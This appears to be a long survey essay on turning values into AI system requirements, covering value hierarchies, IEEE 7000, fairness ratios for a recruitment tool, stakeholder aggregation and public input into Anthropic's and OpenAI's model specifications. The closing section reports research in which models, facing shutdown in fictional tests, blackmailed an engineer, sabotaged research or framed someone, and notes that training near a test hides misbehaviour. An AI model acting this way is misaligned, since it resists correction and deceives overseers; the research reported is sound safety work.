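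An inspector can check the required area per hen with a tape measure, but that area is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. An audience member asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said his approach did not cover it. A team can therefore build a flawless values hierarchy for a recruitment tool that should not have been commissioned.

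Designers call the movement down the hierarchy *specification*. Aizenberg and van den Hoven emphasise that specification is not deduction, because privacy may imply informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure in one setting and something else in another. Each lower item exists "for the sake of" the one above it, whether as a means to it, a goal that contributes to it, something that enables it, or the removal of an obstacle to it. Deleting names from applications, for example, removes one obstacle to equal treatment, so a team that records the deletion as a means of achieving equal treatment has claimed more than it can show.

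The Delft institute's blogger thinks the diagram needs a fourth level, between value and norm, for deciding what the value means. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, designers of a hospital records system might take privacy to mean that only authorised staff can open particular fields. A critic might take it to mean that patients control their own information, so only the patient would have access by default. Both designs protect privacy in some sense, and a team that goes straight from the value to norms may never notice that it chose between two meanings.

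*Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) applies the hierarchy to AI systems, working down to requirements that concern only a system's inputs and outputs. It adds a second stage in which people observe whether the system's behaviour meets those requirements. This suits models whose inner workings are hard to understand, because a tester can check which data went into the recruitment tool and which candidates it shortlisted without knowing how it chose them.

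### The IEEE 7000 process

The hierarchy structures the requirements but doesn't specify who in a company should do what, and when. In 2021, the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard for that purpose. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote it. Spiekermann and Winkler's *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) follows a telemedicine start-up through a version of the process. Patients would speak by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to a highly rated specialist.

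The team first describes how the system will work, where people will use it and whom it will affect, including people who never touch it. Stakeholder representatives then answer three questions, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy:

- *Utilitarianism.* Which values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale?
- *Virtue ethics.* What would it do to the character of the people affected in the long run?
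- *Duty ethics.* Which of the values at stake does the team think important enough to preserve in society?

If the culture where people will use the system has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a question from that tradition. In this case, only the three questions were used. They produced 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms, while the start-up's business plan had listed 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The virtue question led to the most original ideas, for example that doctors who rate each other might become competitive and dishonest.

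A specialist then groups the answers into *core values* and *value qualities*, the specific forms a core value takes. For instance, patients' wishes to control their health data and to stay anonymous are both qualities of privacy. The grouping took several days and produced 14 core values. The specialist mostly counted how often each value came up. However, Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a frequent value can overshadow a more essential one, and they tell specialists to trust their own judgement and then check the result with stakeholders. The team also adds qualities from law and philosophy that nobody mentioned, such as the right to move one's data elsewhere.

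Next, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. They consider, among other things, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and what existing law and ethical guidelines require. In the fashion shop, this would move privacy level with or above helpfulness, whatever the customers had said. At the start-up, the researchers recommended putting the doctors' shared knowledge first, but the chief executive chose equality among patients. This choice affected the whole design, because a platform for knowledge would have stored patient data and shared it among doctors, while one for equality would keep little data and refer patients quickly.

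The team then writes *ethical value requirements*, one or more for each value quality. A requirement for informed consent might be that users can easily agree to data processing, based on information that is instantly accessible and that a layperson can understand. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend attaching minimum thresholds, because companies otherwise satisfy "informed consent" with long legal texts. A numbered Value Register links each requirement back to its value. Many requirements are organisational. None of the five examples for equality at the start-up was technical, and the company had to find specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price, because its database would otherwise have been useless to those patients.

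When a requirement needs a technical solution, the team lists the threats that could stop the system from meeting it and designs a control for each. In the recruitment tool, a threat to equal treatment might be a score that rewards unbroken careers, and the control might be to remove career gaps from the model's inputs. Where health, safety or important legal rights are at stake, the team also assesses the possible damage and records any remaining risk.

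The process has a clear advantage over van de Poel's hierarchy because it requires the team to consider not building the system. It is less clear how well this works once money is committed. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that management in a telemedicine case was reluctant to change a business purpose that was already fixed. They also report that the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. However, the evidence comes from case studies by the method's own developers, and finding more potential harms doesn't establish that the finished product causes fewer.

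### Two versions of the recruitment tool

Suppose an AI system shortlists job applicants from two groups. Its provider and an applicants' organisation agree on the norm that an applicant's group should make little difference to their chance of being shortlisted. They turn this into a requirement that the lower of the two groups' shortlisting rates, divided by the higher, must be at least 0.8. American employment guidelines use the same figure in a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

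Version one of the tool shortlists 50 people from group A and 36 from group B. The selection rates are 25% and 18%, a ratio of 0.72, so it fails. Version two shortlists 50 and 42, which gives rates of 25% and 21% and a ratio of 0.84, so it passes. With 50 people shortlisted from group A, a version passes if it shortlists at least 40 from group B.

Anyone who has the counts can repeat this calculation, which makes the requirement much easier to check than "treat everyone equally". But a different requirement for the same value could have produced a different result. If equal treatment meant that the tool must not see names or gender, version one might have passed. If the two groups were equally qualified and the requirement allowed their rates to differ by at most two percentage points, both versions would have failed, with gaps of seven and four points.

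The ratio also doesn't show how the provider achieved it. Perhaps the engineers stopped the model from penalising career breaks, which brought in six more people from group B. Or perhaps they left the model alone and added a rule that moves six people from group B onto the list. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) point out that measures comparing outcomes across groups are easy to game in that way. The provider could also have passed by shortlisting fewer people from group A, which helps nobody. If version one had shortlisted five fewer, the counts would have been 45 and 36 and the ratio exactly 0.8, with no more people from group B getting an interview.

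The results also depend on chance. If these 400 people are treated as a sample of future applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.49 to 1.05 for version one and from about 0.59 to 1.20 for version two. Both intervals contain 0.8, so the test gives little assurance that version two will still pass with next month's applicants. At the same shortlisting rates, the provider would need roughly 11,000 applicants from each group for version two's whole interval to lie above 0.8. Few employers have that many, but the requirement could at least state a minimum sample size and call for repeated tests.

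Other judgements came before anyone counted:

| Judgement | What a ratio of 0.84 can leave out | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups to compare | A much lower rate for some people within group B, such as women over fifty | Members of the smaller group |
| Whom to count | People whom the advertisement put off applying | Job seekers' organisations |
| Which outcome to measure | Well-qualified people in either group whom the tool passes over | Rejected applicants, and recruiters who know the job |
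| Where to measure it | What happens after shortlisting | Shortlisted applicants whose forms nobody reads |
| Where to set the threshold | Why a 20% shortfall is acceptable and a 21% one is not | Both groups, the employer and regulators |

Where the ratio is measured could matter most. If the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, and 22 come from group A and 8 from group B, the ratio of group B to group A among the applicants the recruiter reads is 0.36.

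People can accept the same figures and still disagree about which measure to use. Kaas and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica called it discriminatory because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The two sides disagreed about which of these facts determines whether the tool is fair, and more testing would not have settled that.

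A rejected applicant is badly placed to contest the requirement, because one rejection gives no information about a ratio. They would need the counts, the definitions of the groups and the reasons for the threshold. If a provider publishes only "passed", no one else can test the requirement.

### An assurance case for a clinical tool

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use assurance cases, which combine many kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system has some property. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends the idea from safety to properties such as fairness. The team states its goal and the context in which it holds, chooses a line of argument, and breaks the goal into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence that a reviewer can challenge.

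Kaas and colleagues apply this to a tool that predicts whether people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers, two of whom are among the paper's authors, selected 42,000 records from 476,000 patients and trained four models on the 20 most commonly recorded variables, then combined their predictions. The top claim is that the tool is fair. Below it is the claim that it doesn't discriminate against patients, and below that, the claim that it doesn't discriminate against marginalised groups of patients. Other claims follow the project through the lifecycle:

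| Phase | Claim to support | Evidence available or still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A suitably diverse team framed the problem | Records of meetings and of who took part |
| Design | The team found and reduced biases in the data | Checks on which patients are over-represented or missing |
| Development | The model uses appropriate variables | A clinician advised on them at several points |
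| Development | The models and performance measures suit the task | A justification, since the team used popular models and its software's default measures |
| Deployment | Clinicians do not carry an unfair burden | Training, and clear rules for when a clinician disagrees with the tool |
| Deployment | The tool remains fair in use | A named, qualified monitor and thresholds for updating or withdrawing it |

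Some of these claims concern clinicians, and a test of predictions across patient groups would miss them. A doctor who follows the tool when it is wrong may take the blame. Doctors may also have to monitor the tool because they are closest to it, which would take time from their patients.

The paper outlines a case but does not complete it. It gives no fairness results for different groups of patients, and much of the deployment evidence is described but would still have to be collected. The outline does show where the argument is weak. For example, the developers filled gaps in the records with averages from other patients, which could make predictions less reliable for groups whose records have more gaps. An accuracy score alone would not have revealed that choice.

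In an assurance case for the recruitment tool, the ratio of 0.84 would be one piece of evidence for one claim. The provider would also have to defend "stayed at least three years" as a measure of a good hire, and the employer would have to show what recruiters do with the list. Burr and Leslie give a similar example from children's services, where a model might treat being taken into care within six months of a visit as proof that a child was "at risk". They want stakeholders involved when the team chooses such a measure, because people can disagree about what it means.

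The provider usually writes its own assurance case, and a neat diagram can make weak evidence look strong. The method therefore depends on a reviewer who has the time and independence to object.

### What the translation loses

Critics of mathematical fairness use the term "formalism trap" for the common mistake of expecting a formula to capture all of fairness. Fairness can depend on procedure and context, and people can contest it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven take this criticism seriously and give the example of a university that wants software to recommend courses. A requirement can easily cover the match between a student's grades and the curriculum, but it is likely to miss the conversation in which a counsellor draws out an interest the student had not thought of, or calms them down before exams.

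They reply that requirements can be social as well as technical. The university could let software draft the plan and keep the counsellor. They also argue that a hierarchy lets stakeholders see the reason for each requirement and challenge the step where they think the meaning was lost. Van de Poel suggests using rival hierarchies to find out whether people disagree about a value's meaning, a norm or only a number. This seems right, provided the hierarchy stays attached to the requirement. An engineer who receives only "ratio of at least 0.8" has no reason to object to meeting it by shortlisting five fewer people from group A.

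In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues object on more practical grounds that hierarchies are static and come with little guidance on how to fill them in. They worked on an app that warns people with a chronic lung disease of flare-ups. In the hierarchy for this app, the value of well-being becomes the norm of making flare-ups less likely, which in turn becomes the requirement that the app calculate the risk and give advice. But an app that sends patients to the doctor at the slightest sign protects their health while adding to the strain on an overstretched health service. Ziegfeld and colleagues therefore want to define acceptable ranges of behaviour, and they developed stakeholder workshops to find them. They piloted the workshop for identifying values with three people from their own institute, so how it works with patients is not yet known.

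Values are harder to turn into testable requirements when a system uses machine learning. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that wants its fraud detector to be free from bias. Even if the office excludes ethnicity, postcodes that stand in for ethnicity, and skewed training data, the model may still learn a biased rule that nobody foresaw or can easily detect. Requirements on inputs are therefore not enough. Umbrello and van de Poel propose introducing the system in small steps and continuing the design process throughout its life, so tests have to be repeated.

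### When requirements collide

To calculate the shortlisting ratio, the provider must know which group each applicant belongs to, but an applicant who values privacy may not want to say. Van de Poel would first look for an innovation that removes the conflict, such as a way to compare the groups without identifying anyone. If none is available, the team can respecify, which means interpreting a value differently. The interpretation of privacy might change from "collect no data on group membership" to "keep it where recruiters cannot see it, and delete it after the test". Kozlovski describes van de Poel doing this for biofuels, where a demand that they not compete with food crops became a demand to minimise the competition.

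Another method, value dams and flows, starts from a survey. Designers avoid features that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose (dams) and favour those that many want (flows). On a platform for sharing code, this led designers to record how often people used a piece of code but not who had searched for it.

Kozlovski objects to these methods on the grounds that some values have no common scale. Suppose one nuclear reactor scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, and another scores 3 and 9. Without a rate for converting one value into the other, adding the scores is meaningless. Kozlovski argues that such options may be "on a par", an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. People can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. This describes the options more accurately than a weighted total does, but the designers still have to choose one and defend their choice.

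Spiekermann and Winkler take the firmer view, following the philosopher Max Scheler, that values have a natural order. They rank respect among doctors above efficiency because people want respect for its own sake. Anyone who doubts that such an order exists will find it a controversial basis for an engineering method. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* more modestly proposes treating a moral obligation as a threshold below which nobody may trade the value away, while allowing trade-offs above it. On that reading, no gain in accuracy could excuse version one's ratio of 0.72, but the provider might reasonably accept 0.84 if reaching 0.90 would make the tool much worse at finding good applicants.

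Stakeholders can also interpret a single value in conflicting ways. *A value hierarchy for inclusive design of heart valve implants* cites van de Poel on this point and lists two grounds for choosing between interpretations: philosophical arguments about whether one is adequate, and practical arguments. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* cites researchers who prefer to keep such ambivalence visible rather than resolve it early. A release test needs one number, but the Value Register can record who disagreed with it and why.

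### Values that resist measurement

Individual attention is harder to test than equal treatment. A participant in van de Poel's lecture remarked that the things that are easy to measure are not necessarily the valuable ones. For example, the employer could require recruiters to keep each application open for at least a minute, but recruiters could meet that requirement without reading the application.

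Design-for-values researchers reply that a requirement can be testable without being a number. Spiekermann and Winkler allow teams to judge whether a threat to a value is realistic when they cannot calculate its probability, and Kaas and colleagues accept meeting records as evidence. The employer could require recruiters to explain a rejection in their own words to any applicant who asks, and have an outside reviewer read a sample of the explanations each month. Two reviewers might disagree about a borderline case, but both would recognise the same paragraph pasted into many letters.

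A requirement of this kind covers what recruiters do as well as what the software does. Van de Poel accepts that this is often necessary. More efficient light bulbs, for example, met their specification, but people installed more lamps in more places, and the expected gains in sustainability did not follow.

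## Values in the choices made before release

A requirement affects a system only if someone acts on it while building the system. The provider of the recruitment tool must decide what the tool is for, which records to train it on, how to label them, what the model should learn to predict and how to adjust it after training. Each choice limits the ones that follow, and some are much harder to reverse than others.

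### Purpose

The provider and the employer first decide whether software should take part in hiring, and in what role. The tool could rank every applicant, or it could search only the rejected applications for qualified people whom recruiters had missed. An employer that wants to save time will prefer the ranking, while one that worries about overlooking people with unusual careers might prefer the search, although it adds work. Bachmann and colleagues identify eight decision points, starting with whether to authorise the use. They expect stakeholders to reject some uses in any form, such as "digital phrenology", the attempt to read people's character from their faces. They also want this decision to cover harm to outsiders, which developers often treat as someone else's responsibility.

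An AI system's purpose is easy to change during planning. Two years later, an employer that uses the system to screen job applicants may have let go the staff who used to read applications, and abandoning the system would mean hiring them again.

### Data

Stakeholders rarely have views about a single training record, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest asking them about the make-up of the whole dataset. Suppose the tool could learn from past hiring decisions, scores on work samples and performance reviews of current staff. Recruiters want these to make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the data, applicants want 10%, 70% and 20%, and current staff want 20%, 60% and 20%. If each group counts equally, averaging gives 30%, 50% and 20%. But a group can shift the average towards its own preference by exaggerating. If the recruiters asked for past decisions only, that share would rise from 30% to 43%. Rules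 that use medians reduce the gain from exaggerating.

People could also vote to exclude whole kinds of data, such as social media posts. Data protection law mostly lets individuals decide about their own data, and Bachmann and colleagues want the people affected to decide collectively as well. In hiring, for example, one applicant can keep their posts private, but if everyone else hands theirs over, the employer may take the refusal as a bad sign.

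Bad data are hard to recall once other people have used them. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) audited two large image collections, ImageNet and Tiny Images, and found offensive categories in them. The audit led the curators of Tiny Images to withdraw it, but they could not recall the copies researchers already had or the models already trained on it.

### Labels

Somebody then has to tell the model which past applicants were good. Suppose three of five recruiters call an old application strong and two call it weak. The provider would usually record the majority's answer, "strong", which engineers call a hard label. It could instead record a soft label, such as "60% strong".

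The better choice depends on why the recruiters disagree. If they were checking whether the applicant held a driving licence, two of them made a mistake, and a vote is a sensible way to find the truth. But a hard label discards two legitimate opinions if the recruiters disagree about what makes a good colleague. Bachmann and colleagues report that soft labels have also improved predictions in several settings, so keeping the disagreement need not reduce accuracy.

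Engineers sometimes give more weight to annotators they consider reliable. If they measure reliability by agreement with other annotators, a recruiter with an unusual view is outvoted and then has less influence on later votes. Applicants rarely label anything, but they may have strong views on which labels should exist, such as whether "culture fit" should be one.

Storing every annotator's answer costs almost nothing. If the provider keeps only the majority labels, it has to pay people to read the applications again to find out where the annotators disagreed.

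In older systems, people also chose the features, the measurements from which a model makes its predictions. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of psychiatrists who pick out measures such as cortical thickness from brain scans. Models increasingly construct their own features, which are much harder to interpret. If nobody understands the features, an applicants' group can't identify one to object to, as it could with a feature called "longest career gap". Ratti still thinks scientists can keep meaningful control by choosing other parts of the system. If the same holds for hiring, the objective deserves particular attention, because people still specify it.

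### Objective

Besides the outcome to predict, the provider chooses how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $p$ be the model's estimate of the probability that an applicant would do well. Interviewing an unsuitable person costs $w$, and rejecting a suitable one costs $m$. The tool should shortlist the applicant when the expected cost of rejection is higher than the expected cost of an interview:

$$p\,m > (1-p)\,w, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{w}{w+m}$$

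If interviewing an unsuitable applicant is as bad as missing a suitable one, the cut-off for an interview is a 50% chance that the applicant is suitable. If missing a suitable applicant is four times as bad, the cut-off falls to 20%, and many more people get interviews. The employer pays for wasted interviews, but much of the harm from a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant, so the cut-off depends on whose losses the team counts.

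Engineers are likely to aim for accuracy by default. Birhane analysed highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and identified 67 values in them. The most common was performance, followed by building on past work, generalisation and efficiency.

Unlike the outcome to predict, the cut-off is cheap to change even after release, because the employer applies it to finished scores.

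### Fine-tuning

If the provider starts from a base model, fine-tuning shapes how the tool writes and what it refuses to do. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose between pairs of answers, engineers train a second model to predict those choices, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. In *constitutional AI*, developers write down principles (the "constitution"), and a model applies them to judge answers. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a base model, so developers can revise it more often. Human feedback is the expensive part to replace, since raters can only judge the answers that developers show them.

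Two choices about that feedback involve value judgments, and the first is who gives it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and stated preferences, and linked these to their ratings of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. A developer can use such data to see whose preferences a pool of raters leaves out.

The other choice is which answers people compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that models tend to produce candidate answers so alike that raters cannot express the main ways in which their values differ. Its remedy is to generate deliberately varied answers, a method used to collect 233,319 comparisons in five countries. The same problem could affect the recruitment tool's rejection letters. If every draft is courteous and vague, applicants who would prefer a blunt reason cannot show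 it.

### A formal model of stakeholder control

Disagreement runs through all these choices, and Bachmann and colleagues offer a common way to describe how a system handles it:

$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) = Y$$

Here $f$ is the AI system, $X$ is an input and $Y$ is the output. There are $n$ stakeholders, and $P_i$ is what stakeholder $i$ has said they want. In one example, a chatbot helps school pupils find university courses. The input is a pupil's question about what to study if they like video games. Education authorities want the chatbot to include both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to cover scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want to be featured prominently.

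For any input, the system resembles a voting rule, since it picks one output from many and may or may not take people's preferences into account. The company that controls the system is not one of the $n$ stakeholders, because it chooses $f$.

This comparison lets Bachmann and colleagues borrow *axioms*, properties that a good voting rule should have. They write $Y_1 \succeq_i^X Y_2$ when stakeholder $i$ likes output $Y_1$ at least as much as $Y_2$ on input $X$, and $Y_1 \succ_i^X Y_2$ when the stakeholder likes $Y_1$ strictly more.

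*Participation* requires that nobody gets a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. For every stakeholder $i$:

$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) \succeq_i^X f(X, P_1, \dots, P_{i-1}, P_{i+1}, \dots, P_n)$$

A recruitment tool would violate this if applicants told it they needed part-time hours, hoping for a suitable job, and it ranked them lower as a result.

*Pareto efficiency* requires the system to avoid an output if another possible one is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody:

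$$\text{if } Y_1 \succeq_i^X Y_2 \text{ for all } i \text{ and } Y_1 \succ_i^X Y_2 \text{ for some } i, \text{ then } f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) \neq Y_2$$

A provider that satisfied both axioms would have ruled out some bad behaviour without showing that stakeholders had any control. A system that ignores everybody satisfies participation, because speaking and staying silent lead to the same result. An output that one stakeholder loves and everyone else hates can be Pareto-efficient if any change would make that one person worse off.

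No one can prove that a large model always satisfies an axiom, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations. To test the participation axiom, a provider could take 200 inputs with five stakeholders each and run the system with and without each stakeholder's preferences, giving 1,000 comparisons. If taking part leaves the stakeholder worse off in 60 of them, the violation rate is 6%. Because most AI systems give different outputs on different runs, the provider would have to repeat each comparison to separate real violations from chance.

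Pareto efficiency is harder to test because nobody can list every possible output. One option is to sample alternatives and look for any that all stakeholders would accept and some would prefer to the official answer. A more practical option is to produce one answer that ignores the stakeholders and run the same test on it. If that answer passes for 9 of the 200 inputs, consulting people made the result worse in 4.5% of cases.

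Somebody still has to determine which output each stakeholder prefers. People supply a sentence or a few comparisons, and another model usually infers their other preferences, so the count includes that model's mistakes. The provider could estimate the number of mistakes by checking a sample of these inferred preferences with the stakeholders themselves. Bachmann and colleagues have not yet applied these measures to a real system.

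### Seventy raters against thirty

Neither axiom protects a minority that keeps losing. Suppose 100 people compare two styles of rejection letter on ten similar cases. Each time, the same 70 prefer a short letter and the other 30 prefer a longer one that gives reasons. If the provider takes a majority vote on each case, the short letter wins all ten. Each result is Pareto-efficient because any change would disappoint 70 people, but the other 30 have had no influence on any of the results.

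Reinforcement learning from human feedback can have the same effect without a vote. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, a 70–30 split gives the short letter a score advantage of $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. The minority's preferences make this gap smaller, but a model that learns to produce the highest-scoring letter will still write a short one every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, which reduces the effect.

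A proportional rule gives each group influence in line with its size. In one simple version, the majority gains 0.7 credits before each case and the minority gains 0.3. The group with more credit chooses the letter and then loses one credit. Ties go to the majority.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's credit | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
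| Minority's credit | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Letter | Short | Long | Short | Short | Short | Long | Short | Short | Long | Short |

The minority now gets three letters out of ten. Bachmann and colleagues call this fairness over a series of decisions "temporal fairness". They also want a rule to give extra weight to people whom a particular decision strongly affects.

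Proportionality suits matters of taste better than questions of right and wrong. If 30 raters wanted the letters to conceal discrimination, they shouldn't get a proportional share of letters that do. The raters may also not be the people who receive the letters. Letting each applicant choose a style would be better still, since nobody would have to lose. But applicants can't each choose their own rule for who gets an interview.

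### Public input at Anthropic

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried letting the public write a constitution. About 1,000 Americans went online to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers kept the rules that had support across groups with different opinions, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it. For comparison, they trained another model on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

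The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. The experiment produced a research model, but Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

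Bachmann and colleagues object that this process offers no formal guarantees and doesn't use established results about voting. They would treat the rules as candidates in an election with many winners, so that each group of voters gets a fair share of the constitution. In the letter example, requiring agreement across groups would have ruled out both styles and left the choice to the company. An election with many winners would avoid that but could put contradictory rules into the same constitution, and the developer would then have to decide what the model does when they conflict.

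### Public input at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's preferences with the Model Spec, a document OpenAI had already written to set out how its models should behave. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its reasoning models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and compared the rankings.

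People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may sometimes have matched people's because of that training rather than because of the Spec.

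The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. A reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they improved agreement, and a researcher read the responses and proposed changes by hand. The manual method was slower but caught things the model missed, for example that participants would want an assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt, and nobody took the final wording back to the participants.

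According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants had also supported allowing more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and postponed the second. The rejection is defensible, since participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about what a million tailored messages might do, but the company still decided which of the public's wishes to overrule.

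*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for how much power the public has over a company's decisions. At Level 0, the company decides alone. At Level 1, a public process informs the company, which chooses the question and interprets the result. At Level 2, the public's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance, and at Level 3 the company cannot veto it. The paper describes Anthropic's experiment as arguably a move from Level 0 to Level 1. OpenAI's survey also fits the description of Level 1. The paper's example of Level 4 is a company that commits to a binding process every year, or each time before it deploys a newly trained base model.

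The survey's data also show how condensing many opinions into a few rules can remove some of them. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) produced two versions of a dataset from the criteria that participants had rated or written for each prompt. One version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including conflicting ones, and the other keeps up to four that are popular and compatible. One prompt came from a manager who thought women too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, and some wanted it to stay neutral and not scold. The short version includes neither view. Under its criteria, the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short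 version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

They then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria predicted the group's combined ranking better, ordering about three-quarters of the pairs correctly. The criteria are therefore a fair guide to what the group wants on average, but a poor guide to what any particular person wants.

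### The companies' documents in 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since the survey. In its *Model Release Notes*, it credits the survey with several improvements in the September 2025 version. That version also sorted the Spec's rules and other instructions into five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. When instructions conflict, the higher level prevails, and no one can override a root rule in conversation. OpenAI added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant in October 2025, and principles for users under 18 in December. The August 2026 revision includes guidance on how models should relate to teenagers and deal with false premises. The notes on these last three revisions do not mention the survey.

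When OpenAI published the survey, it warned that public proposals were less likely to succeed if they concerned higher levels of this hierarchy. Public input therefore has the best chance of affecting the defaults, which users and developers can often change for themselves, and the least chance of affecting the rules that nobody can opt out of. Influence over the defaults still matters, because many people never change them.

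OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains who writes the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. Outsiders can comment. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a policy.

Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. The version it used in 2023 was a list of separate principles. In January 2026, it published a much longer one that explains how Claude should act and why. Anthropic also trains its models on documents about the constitution, so the text is training material as well as a public statement.

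### Whether written values become behaviour

OpenAI accepts that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, so training may not have caught up. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. To track the gaps, OpenAI published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible.

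Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the problem of new situations at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional test scenarios. In one, a model reading a company's emails learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, which did not prepare it to work on its own with access to email.

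Researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which the model behaves well when faced with temptations similar to those in the test scenarios. They then measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
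| Similar temptations, with good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the ethical reasons spelled out | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The model learned little from examples that only showed good behaviour and much more from examples that explained the reasons for it. The last row is the most interesting because its examples, in which a user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, are quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader assessment, while training on temptations similar to those in the test improved test scores without much reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. Much of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour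 rate was 19%.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories did not target blackmail.

Stakeholders who want a value built into a system would do well to supply reasons along with the rule. A requirement such as "do not mark down career breaks", with no reason attached, resembles the training that moved the rate from 22% to 15%. An explanation of why career breaks are weak evidence about ability might carry over to part-time work or long illness, though nobody has tested this on a recruitment tool.

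In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Some of the trained values seem to have attached to the character called Claude and not to everything the model does. A company that uses Claude but names its assistant "Robin" might therefore benefit less from Anthropic's training than it expects, although the evidence comes from one older model in a fictional setting.

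How long the gains last is also uncertain. They survived a further round of reinforcement learning, and alignment improved during it, but the tasks in that round were meant to make the model harmless. Training on programming or sales might have a different effect. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a project in which AI agents devised alignment training, and acknowledges that nobody tested whether that project's gains would persist after extensive training on other tasks.

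Training a model on examples close to a test also makes the test less useful. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour then becomes harder to detect but not much rarer. They admit that even their broader assessment cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not think of.

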